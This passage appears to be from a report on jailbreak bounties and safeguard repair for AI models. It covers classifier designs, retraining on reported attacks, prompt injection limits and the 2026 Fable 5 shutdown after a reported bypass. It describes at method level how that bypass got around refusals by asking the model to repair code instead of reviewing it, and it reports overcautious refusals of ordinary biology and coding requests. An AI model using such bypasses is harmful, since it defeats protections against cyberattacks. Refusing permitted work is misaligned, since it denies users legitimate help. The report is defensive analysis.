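| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
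|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. If the oldest safeguard design added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%.

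The gains in accuracy are less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but those figures come from different classifiers and different traffic. Refusals fell by about a third relative to the older design included in their own comparison. The difference in security could easily be chance, because testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system and would have found between one and two at the previous system's rate.

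Safeguards that most customers would barely notice can also burden a few people heavily, and a biologist might find Fable 5 unusable. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported Anthropic's figure that the model's safeguards switched users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. But Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93% when a weaker model answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

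Programmers had similar trouble after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026. it-daily described cases in which the model wouldn't look for unused lines of code. It also reported that a project could set off the classifier by containing words such as "unsafe" or "hook", which are common in ordinary programming.

### Retraining on a reported jailbreak

A bounty report gives the company an example of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender could learn from one such example. They started with a single successful example of each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screened incoming prompts.

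The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen, such as the same trick in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. When the team retrained it without the variations, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all 1,000.

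Peng and colleagues also tried text filters that matched the wording of the attacks. These worked well on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones. Such a filter is quick to make and easy to check, but it does little to stop someone who can rephrase a request.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested repeated updates to a classifier. The classifier learned to block attacks built from a fixed template after two updates, but needed more for encoded requests and requests in Zulu. It kept its accuracy on familiar prompts, which matters because retraining on new material can make a classifier less accurate on older material.

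These were laboratory tests. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a similar system that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used in its product since April 2026. A typical update takes about 16 hours:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples in about five hours.
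3. Another set of automated checks removes bad samples and concentrates the rest on the current classifier's mistakes, in about three hours.
4. The company retrains the classifier in about six hours and tests it on the new threat and on all the earlier ones.

Two of the six updates studied in detail needed another round of training and took about 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

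For a new jailbreaking technique, most of the harmless samples are ordinary requests rewritten in the style of the attacks, so the classifier learns that the style alone is not a sign of harm. For a new harmful subject, the harmless samples cover the same subject, so the classifier has to learn which requests about it are dangerous. As a result, the updated classifier can block fewer harmless requests than the one it replaces. On a test of role-play prompts, Sangfor's original classifier blocked 67% of the harmless ones, while the updated version blocked 1.7% and caught slightly more of the harmful ones.

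Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly to stop anyone from poisoning the system with misleading reports. An AI company that automatically retrained its classifier on public bounty submissions would take a serious risk, because an attacker could submit false examples to corrupt it. The company would therefore still need to triage reports even if retraining cost nothing.

### What happens when attackers adapt

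Peng and colleagues wrote their altered attacks in advance. A real attacker can try a prompt on the repaired system, see it fail and change it, which is a harder test of the repair. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the retraining worked might design attacks to exploit it.

In Sangfor's tests, five updates aimed at other threats added little protection against attacks that disguise a request as mathematics. Ming and colleagues scored each version of the classifier on these attacks from 0 to 100, penalising both missed attacks and false alarms. The original version scored 58. The five updates raised the score to only 69, and an update aimed at mathematical disguises then raised it to 97.

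Anthropic's testers had more freedom to adapt. They found four jailbreaks that got its older design to answer all eight forbidden questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The bounty participants found none for the first two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools. No tester found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

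Even a fix that attackers can get past may make their attacks less useful. To get past Anthropic's older classifiers, attackers had to make their requests so convoluted that the model performed worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a difficult science test, and the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference suggests that a clever attacker might find an attack that reduces performance less.

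Developers now expect to fix jailbreaks repeatedly. OpenAI described a cycle in which the UK AI Security Institute attacked its biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again. After OpenAI fixed the cyber jailbreaks that the institute had found in GPT-5.6, the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones, according to Penligent. Fixes seem to work well against people who copy a known jailbreak and less well against people who can invent a new one, but they are still worthwhile because far more people can copy than invent.

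### Training, rerouting and bans

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. This protects against attacks that the classifiers miss, but it is slower and more expensive than updating a small classifier, and it can change how the model responds to unrelated requests. It may also add little protection. Sharma and colleagues tested several versions of a model on a sample of prompts from the 2024 bounty. Without safety training, the model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because many attackers had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers. Safety training reduced this to 14%, a classifier on requests to 2%, and classifiers on both requests and answers to 0.5%.

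Newer training methods may do better. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer would be safe, whereas earlier models mainly learned to judge whether the user meant harm. GPT-5 can therefore explain a risky subject in general terms without giving usable instructions. OpenAI found that this improved safety, especially on questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers nevertheless claimed to have jailbroken the model.

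Rerouting sends a risky request to a less capable model, so users lose some quality but still get an answer. A company can reroute a whole subject from the day of launch, before it can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic said that without rerouting it would have had to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the biology classifier. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* described a similar arrangement for newer models, in which the user is notified and security professionals and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through separate programmes.

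Rerouting to a weaker model protects the public only if that model is hard to jailbreak or can't do much harm. NBC News found a jailbreak that failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5 but consistently worked on GPT-5 mini, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. ChatGPT was switching users to GPT-5 mini when they reached their usage limits, not for safety reasons.

Monitoring after the fact can catch jailbreaks that got past every other safeguard. A company can review old conversations with slower and more careful methods than it could use while a customer waits, then ban the attacker's account and retrain the classifier on what it found. Because the attacker already has the answer by then, Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when misuse takes many exchanges over a long period, or when people try a jailbreak on something trivial first. Rapid response comes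 too late when a single answer could cause a disaster.

A banned user may also open another account. Reviewing conversations requires the company to keep them, which some customers dislike. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have meant handing over its private questions.

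Anthropic also discourages repeated attempts by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered. It does this to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Someone who tries thousands of prompts pays for the failures. An ordinary user whom the classifier blocks by mistake can also be charged, though Anthropic says it charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives.

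### Prompt injection needs a different repair

Retraining can make a model better at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page or an email, but it doesn't ensure that the model will always distinguish them from the user's own. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the form's contents separately, but language models still have no equivalent fix.

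More lasting fixes limit what an agent can do after it reads untrustworthy content, so they work however cleverly the attacker words the hidden text. If the agent that sent a resignation letter after reading hidden text in an email had needed its user's approval to send messages, the attack would have produced only a draft. A developer can also split the work between two models. One reads a web page and returns only a price or a date, and the other decides what to do without ever seeing the page.

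Approval requests also make the agent less useful, since people use agents to avoid doing each step themselves. If an agent asks for approval too often, its user will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. The developer has to decide which actions are serious enough to justify an interruption. Making payments, deleting files and messaging strangers are obvious candidates.

Permission controls also have the advantage that ordinary code enforces them. If a researcher finds a way around one, as several did with the permission prompts in Claude Code, engineers can look for the fault and repair it, much as with the Pixel bug. Gal-Or and colleagues' model of software therefore fits a bounty on an agent's permissions better than it fits a bounty on jailbreaks.

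### Weights that people have already downloaded

All the fixes described so far depend on the developer controlling the model. An open-weight developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can copy them. The developer can later release a safer version, but it can't delete the old copies or make anyone stop using them.

Downloaded software has the same limitation, but its users usually want the patch because the flaw puts them at risk. With a jailbreak, the user may be the attacker, who has good reason to keep the old version. The developer also cannot watch for misuse or ban an account when the model runs on someone else's computer.

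Users can also remove a model's safeguards by leaving out any separate classifier and training the model further until it stops refusing. FAR.AI has studied this kind of removal, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Removal is hardly necessary for some open-weight models. NBC News reported that two from OpenAI consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

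An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The developer can still learn from a bounty which problems to avoid in its next model, but the bounty can't protect anyone from the current one.

Open-weight models also limit what fixes to hosted models can achieve. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a safeguard on a new ability gives society months to prepare before a similar ability is available without one.

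### How long does a fix take?

Google says that jailbreaks need long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Results from Peng and colleagues and from Sangfor support Barton-Cooper and Gleave, as long as a fix means blocking a known technique and its close variants.

Google has a stronger case if a fix means a model that resists techniques nobody has thought of yet. The strongest safeguards that FAR.AI tested in July 2026 took more than a year of steady investment, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Gleave had been fairly pessimistic about building effective defences until recently, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* notes. Anthropic's draft severity scale also lets the company rate a jailbreak as more serious if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and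 would take a long time to fix.

But the long-term problem doesn't explain why Google's own model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was so easy to break. Other developers already had defences against the attacks that worked on it, so Google could have blocked many of them without solving any open research problem. Once a company has a good classifier and a process for updating it, a report of a new technique should usually lead to a partial fix within days or weeks.

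Few companies have published fix times that would test this. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours is measured from when staff open a case, so it excludes the time the attack went unnoticed, and it applies to a small classifier that handles single exchanges. Anthropic announced a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, 18 days after the US government restricted the model, and reported that it blocked the technique in question more than 99% of the time. That was an emergency, with the product off the market and the government involved, so the 18 days may not be typical.

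By comparison, Google took about five months to patch the Pixel lock screen, and Meta took four months to fully fix its leaking chatbot. A jailbreak fix can evidently be faster than a software patch, though less complete. Anthropic has since promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in its most severe class, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

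## What happened when a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and patch flaws in their own software before criminals found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tried to sell a similar model to everyone else.

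On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Anyone who fully defeated those safeguards would gain access to the hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April.

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working to prevent jailbreaks. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours red teaming the safeguards (attacking them, with Anthropic's permission, to find weaknesses). None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks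 would still be possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

Fable 5 was on the market for three days.

### From a report to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. During launch week, its researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

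On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. A source cited in 张's *Fable 5被封禁前24小时*, a Chinese account of the 24 hours before the ban, said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If that is right, officials were already looking for problems with the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

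The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials. He defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but didn't agree to a withdrawal.

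At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls that required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

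### What the technique produced

Anthropic sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had criticised the secrecy rules in OpenAI's first bounty. According to her description in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

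Anthropic later reported that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

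These results are strong evidence that the report itself gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about harder targets, because the tests used known and planted flaws and so can't show whether the technique would also have helped Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability.

Anthropic also described the behaviour as routine defensive work, which is slightly too favourable. Under its own rules for Fable 5, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits because they help attackers more directly than a list of flaws does. The safeguards should therefore have stopped one of the outputs in Amazon's report, even if a much weaker model could have written it. In practice, exploits are hard to distinguish from defensive work, because a script that checks whether a patch works often has to trigger the original flaw.

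### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, explained its position the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. On this view, a bypass that could give the public access to such a weapon was serious almost by definition.

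Anthropic's earlier warnings make this argument harder to dismiss. On Friday morning officials knew that a trusted company had bypassed the safeguards, and they couldn't yet know how much further the method would go. Taking a model offline for a few days is a modest precaution if the alternative might be a wave of attacks on banks or power grids. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had started working on a fix or paused access instead of treating the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

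Officials had other grievances. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off the organisation, a telecommunications firm, and had not needed the threat to do so. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the export controls were related to earlier disputes.

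It is unclear how much of this anyone told Anthropic before the launch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But sources close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Both accounts could be true if one agency was arguing for controls inside the government while others dealt with the company.

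### The case against the ban

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to the standard behind it. Every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so Anthropic argued that a rule that one jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It didn't dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical criteria. It also said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

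Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was also on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick had used powers that Congress never designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a jailbreak. People who defend software constantly ask AI to fix a file, explain why the fix matters and write a test for it. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence, and that attackers could use foreign and open-weight models not covered by US export controls anyway.

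Moussouris's opinion carries weight because she helped create bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and had read the paper. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution, although she said the company wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Techzine's *Fix this code* reported that more than a hundred other security experts called for the government to lift the controls. Their appeal is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the paper contained, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

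### How Anthropic got the model back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge which future jailbreaks were dangerous.

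On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, Fable 5 may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a new attack with the same aim.

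Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, but right that a fix would make the model less useful to them. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though it gave no figure. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the extra refusals programmers face are meant to stop something that an attacker could do with Haiku 4.5.

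The government had reason to ask for the classifier anyway, since it couldn't easily lift an emergency order while the flaw behind it remained. But it accepted much less than a model that nobody could jailbreak, and the change probably didn't make the public much safer. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

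### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration had argued over whether the jailbreak was serious without an agreed way to measure this. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level.

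| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Greatly speeds up the work of experts | Other tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Works on many | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs great skill and many attempts |
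| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on that axis is rated CJS-0 without further assessment.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly because it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew how to defend. The same jailbreak today would be a CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

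By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic's central argument in June has become the most important rule in its scale. It is sensible to consider what an attacker gains, but Anthropic has too much at stake to be a neutral author of the rule.

The scale also gives little weight to what the jailbreak might lead to, which was the government's main worry. Assessors can raise a level for several reasons, such as when a jailbreak is more dangerous combined with others, but they can never lower it below the calculated score. This gives them some room to act on suspicion about a technique that has so far produced only minor results. A regulator might reasonably want a separate category for such techniques that gives the company a few days to find out what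 the technique can do before anyone decides on a recall.

A jailbreak's severity is measured against what other tools offer, including other AI models, so its rating falls when a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards. For a single jailbreak this is correct, because blocking it would achieve little while the competitor's model is available. But if every company reasons this way, several models could offer the same dangerous help without any of their developers having a jailbreak rated severe enough to fix. FAR.AI's July tests, in which two of four leading models were cheap to jailbreak, suggest that this could happen.

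In November the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, proposed its own framework. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate ordinary software flaws. A scale from the Forum is more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft, although governments don't have to follow either.

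### Who hears about the next jailbreak

Anthropic also changed who would learn of a jailbreak and when. It announced its unpaid HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on the day the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test the model and its safeguards before broad release, working alongside Anthropic's technical staff. The government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the main benefit may be that the results reach the officials who decide whether a jailbreak justifies a ban. Testing does little to prevent a dispute if different people run the tests and make that decision.

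Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak through HackerOne can therefore expect officials to hear about it. This is probably good for public safety and makes it harder for Anthropic to play down a serious report, but it might also make the company slightly less eager to receive one.

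Some researchers may also become less willing to report jailbreaks. In July, the researcher known as Pliny, who is famous for publishing them, said that a universal jailbreak was being withheld, partly to avoid further bans. Outsiders can't examine the attack to check this claim. The motive is understandable, though, since many people who break models for fun also use them for work and would lose access along with everyone else. Keeping a universal jailbreak secret stops others from copying it, but if the developer doesn't hear of it either, the flaw stays open for the next person who finds it.

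### What the case means for release dates

A single report of a narrow jailbreak can halt sales of a newly released model. Anthropic lost about 18 days of sales of its best model just after releasing it, when it had filed to go public and its competitors were still selling theirs. Before June, a company could reasonably have planned to fix a narrow jailbreak after release, but now it has to allow for a small chance that one will lead to a recall.

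More red teaming would not necessarily have reduced that chance. Testers had already worked for thousands of hours, and if one of them had noticed that Fable 5 would repair insecure code, Anthropic might well have judged the behaviour harmless and launched anyway. Anthropic had no agreement with the government about which jailbreaks would be tolerable. Reaching one requires time for negotiation and official review before release, which wouldn't necessarily remove any flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

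Anthropic's history with the administration was unusual, so other companies may face a smaller risk. An official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, so more companies should face the risk as their models reach it.

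The case also shows that a flaw reported outside a bounty programme may not stay between the finder and the developer. Amazon took the first step in coordinated disclosure by telling Anthropic about the flaw privately. But it hadn't joined a bounty programme that barred it from telling anyone else, and within days its chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary. A bigger reward would hardly have changed this, because even OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is trivial to a company with billions invested in Anthropic.

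Gal-Or and colleagues assume that early publicity costs a vendor less than an attack would, so their *x* is below one. For Fable 5 it was probably far above one. Attackers could have gotten the same results from cheaper models, so misuse of this technique would have cost Anthropic little, while news of it took the product offline. A company in this position has a strong financial reason to want finders to keep even minor flaws confidential. But its NDAs bind only the people who sign them, and the partners, competitors and government testers most able to get a model withdrawn have little reason to join a bounty.

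## Does the earlier-release result hold when the flaws are jailbreaks?

Gal-Or and colleagues derived their result for software whose flaws engineers can remove. In their model, a vendor with a bounty releases earlier because it expects each leftover flaw to cost it less. The result holds for an AI company only if a bounty reduces the cost of a leftover jailbreak, and releasing earlier matters only if more testing would have helped.

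The table shows how well the model's main assumptions fit three kinds of flaw. The judgements in the table and all the calculations that follow are this report's own.

| Assumption | Code defects | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing removes flaws | Yes, slowly | Partly | It makes them harder to find but seldom removes them all |
| The first discovery closes the flaw | Usually | Sometimes | Often not, if an attacker uses it quietly |
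| Participants keep quiet | Usually, until the patch | Usually, until the fix | Yes under an NDA, but many finders never sign one |
| A report leads to a fix | Yes | Yes for permissions, partly for the model | Partly |
| The vendor bears the loss | Largely | Largely | Often only a small part |
| The vendor alone picks the date | Yes | Mostly | Less so for the most capable models |

### Does testing make jailbreaks rarer?

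In the model, *K(t)* is the chance that a severe flaw remains at release. If we take that definition literally, *K(t)* is close to 100% for jailbreaks however long a company tests, since the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every AI system it examined. If waiting can't lower *K*, the company may as well release at once, with or without a bounty.

It is more useful to treat *K* as the chance that an attacker with limited time and money finds a jailbreak that does serious harm. Work before release can reduce that chance considerably. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four successful entrants in its public challenge needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. After getting seven of the eight answers, nobody got the last one in under three hours. An attacker willing to spend only a weekend would probably have failed.

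These results came from an earlier set of classifiers. Anthropic warned that the ones it deployed were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to bypass.

Most of the improvement also came from building new safeguards. A company that spends a month only searching for jailbreaks learns how weak its defences are but doesn't strengthen them. How fast *K* falls therefore depends on how the company uses the time. Once it has installed the best classifiers it knows how to build, another month may achieve little.

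We can apply the earlier numerical example to that case by keeping the hackers and the sums of money the same and changing *K(t)* from 0.9*e*^(−*t*/20), which falls by about 5% a week, to 0.6*e*^(−*t*/200), which falls by about 0.5% a week. A vendor without a bounty now releases after about 1.8 weeks, and a vendor with one after about 1.4. The bounty still brings the release forward, but only by about three days, and the residual risk at launch is just under 60% either way.

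The bounty does more for safety in this version. The best payment rises from 3.4 to 5.8 because the flaw is more likely to be present, and the overall chance that a malicious hacker finds it first falls from 39.9% to 33.8%. The public keeps nearly all of this benefit because the vendor gives up almost no useful testing by releasing earlier, whereas in the original example the earlier release cancelled most of the benefit. If testing does little against jailbreaks, a bounty is unlikely to be the reason for a hasty launch.

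### Does the first discovery close the flaw?

In the model, even a malicious hacker's discovery leads to a fix, because the attack alerts the vendor. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that several attackers might quietly exploit the same flaw, but treat this as an exception.

Attackers may normally use jailbreaks without the developer noticing. A company hit by ransomware knows within hours, but when someone gets a chatbot to explain a step in making a weapon, there is no victim to complain, at least at first. The developer has only a conversation that its classifiers allowed. Several attackers could use the same jailbreak for months without knowing about each other.

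A jailbreak that stays open longer does more damage, which gives the company more reason to test before release but also makes a bounty more valuable. In the model, an ethical hacker who finds a flaw after criminals do saves the vendor nothing because the flaw is already closed. With a jailbreak, a report can still end an attack that has been going on unnoticed, so a company should be willing to pay for reports of jailbreaks that criminals found first.

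A developer can bring its situation closer to the model's assumptions by looking for hidden misuse. Besides checking past conversations with slower classifiers, Anthropic said in 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks. The better this works, the sooner the company repairs a flaw that an attacker has found, and the less it needs a bounty to learn about jailbreaks already in use.

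### Can a company buy silence?

Gal-Or and colleagues assume that everyone in a bounty programme follows its disclosure rules, which removes the cost of early publication, *xL*. The NDAs in the private biology programmes should prevent early publication at least as well as ordinary bounty rules do. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 began with a finder who had signed no NDA.

Suppose half of the flaws reported under a programme still became public early. In the example, early publication costs a fifth of the breach loss, so each report would cost the vendor a tenth of that loss on average, plus the bounty. This would have the same effect as a partial fix and roughly halve the shift in the release date.

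Strict secrecy also weakens the timing effect even when everyone obeys it. Part of an ethical hacker's reward in the model is the gain in reputation, *r*, and a finder who can never mention a jailbreak gets little of it. If the NDA removes the whole gain in the example, the vendor has to raise its best bounty from 3.4 to 4.1. It then releases at about week 12.6 instead of 12.2, compared with 13.3 without a bounty.

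Disputes over grading may reduce the expected reward further. In a footnote, Gal-Or and colleagues consider a vendor that wrongly downgrades a severe flaw with probability φ, so that a hacker expects to gain only (1 − φ)(*r* + *p*). They set φ to zero in their analysis, but it is probably well above zero for jailbreaks, because companies grade them by criteria that finders often can't see. A researcher who expects a one-in-four chance of a wrong downgrade will value a $50,000 prize at $37,500.

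On the other hand, silence matters more to a company that fears a recall. If publication hurts the company as much as a breach (*x* = 1), a company without a bounty tests until about week 15.5, while one whose bounty guarantees silence still releases at week 12.2. The gap grows from just over one week to more than three.

### What if the fix is only partial?

Retraining a classifier can block a reported technique and its close variants, but some rewordings may still get through. To represent this, let *w* be the share of the breach loss *L* that a flaw still costs the vendor after an ethical hacker reports it. Each report then costs the vendor *p* + *wL* instead of *p*. At any level of residual risk, the vendor's best bounty falls by *wL*/2.

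| Version of the original example | Best bounty | Release (week) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, complete fix (*w* = 0) | 3.4 | 12.2 | 49% |
| Bounty, partial fix (*w* = 0.1) | 1.4 | 12.8 | 47% |
| Bounty, partial fix (*w* = 0.2) | 0 | 13.3 | 46% |
| No bounty | None | 13.3 | 46% |

When a reported flaw still costs a tenth of the breach loss, a bounty brings the release forward by only about half a week. When it costs a fifth, the bounty no longer brings the release forward. Early publication also costs a fifth of the breach loss in this example, so a private report is then no cheaper for the vendor than a public one. Payments could still help ethical hackers find the flaw before attackers do, but at this level of risk the improvement isn't worth the money.

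This calculation assumes that the cost of early publication already includes any harm that continues after the fix. If a partial fix adds to that cost instead, a vendor without a bounty also becomes more cautious and, when *w* is 0.2, waits until about week 13.9 to release. A programme that keeps finders quiet still brings the release forward by about 0.6 weeks, even though the vendor pays nothing for reports. Partial fixes therefore remove the effect of the payments more reliably than the effect of the secrecy.

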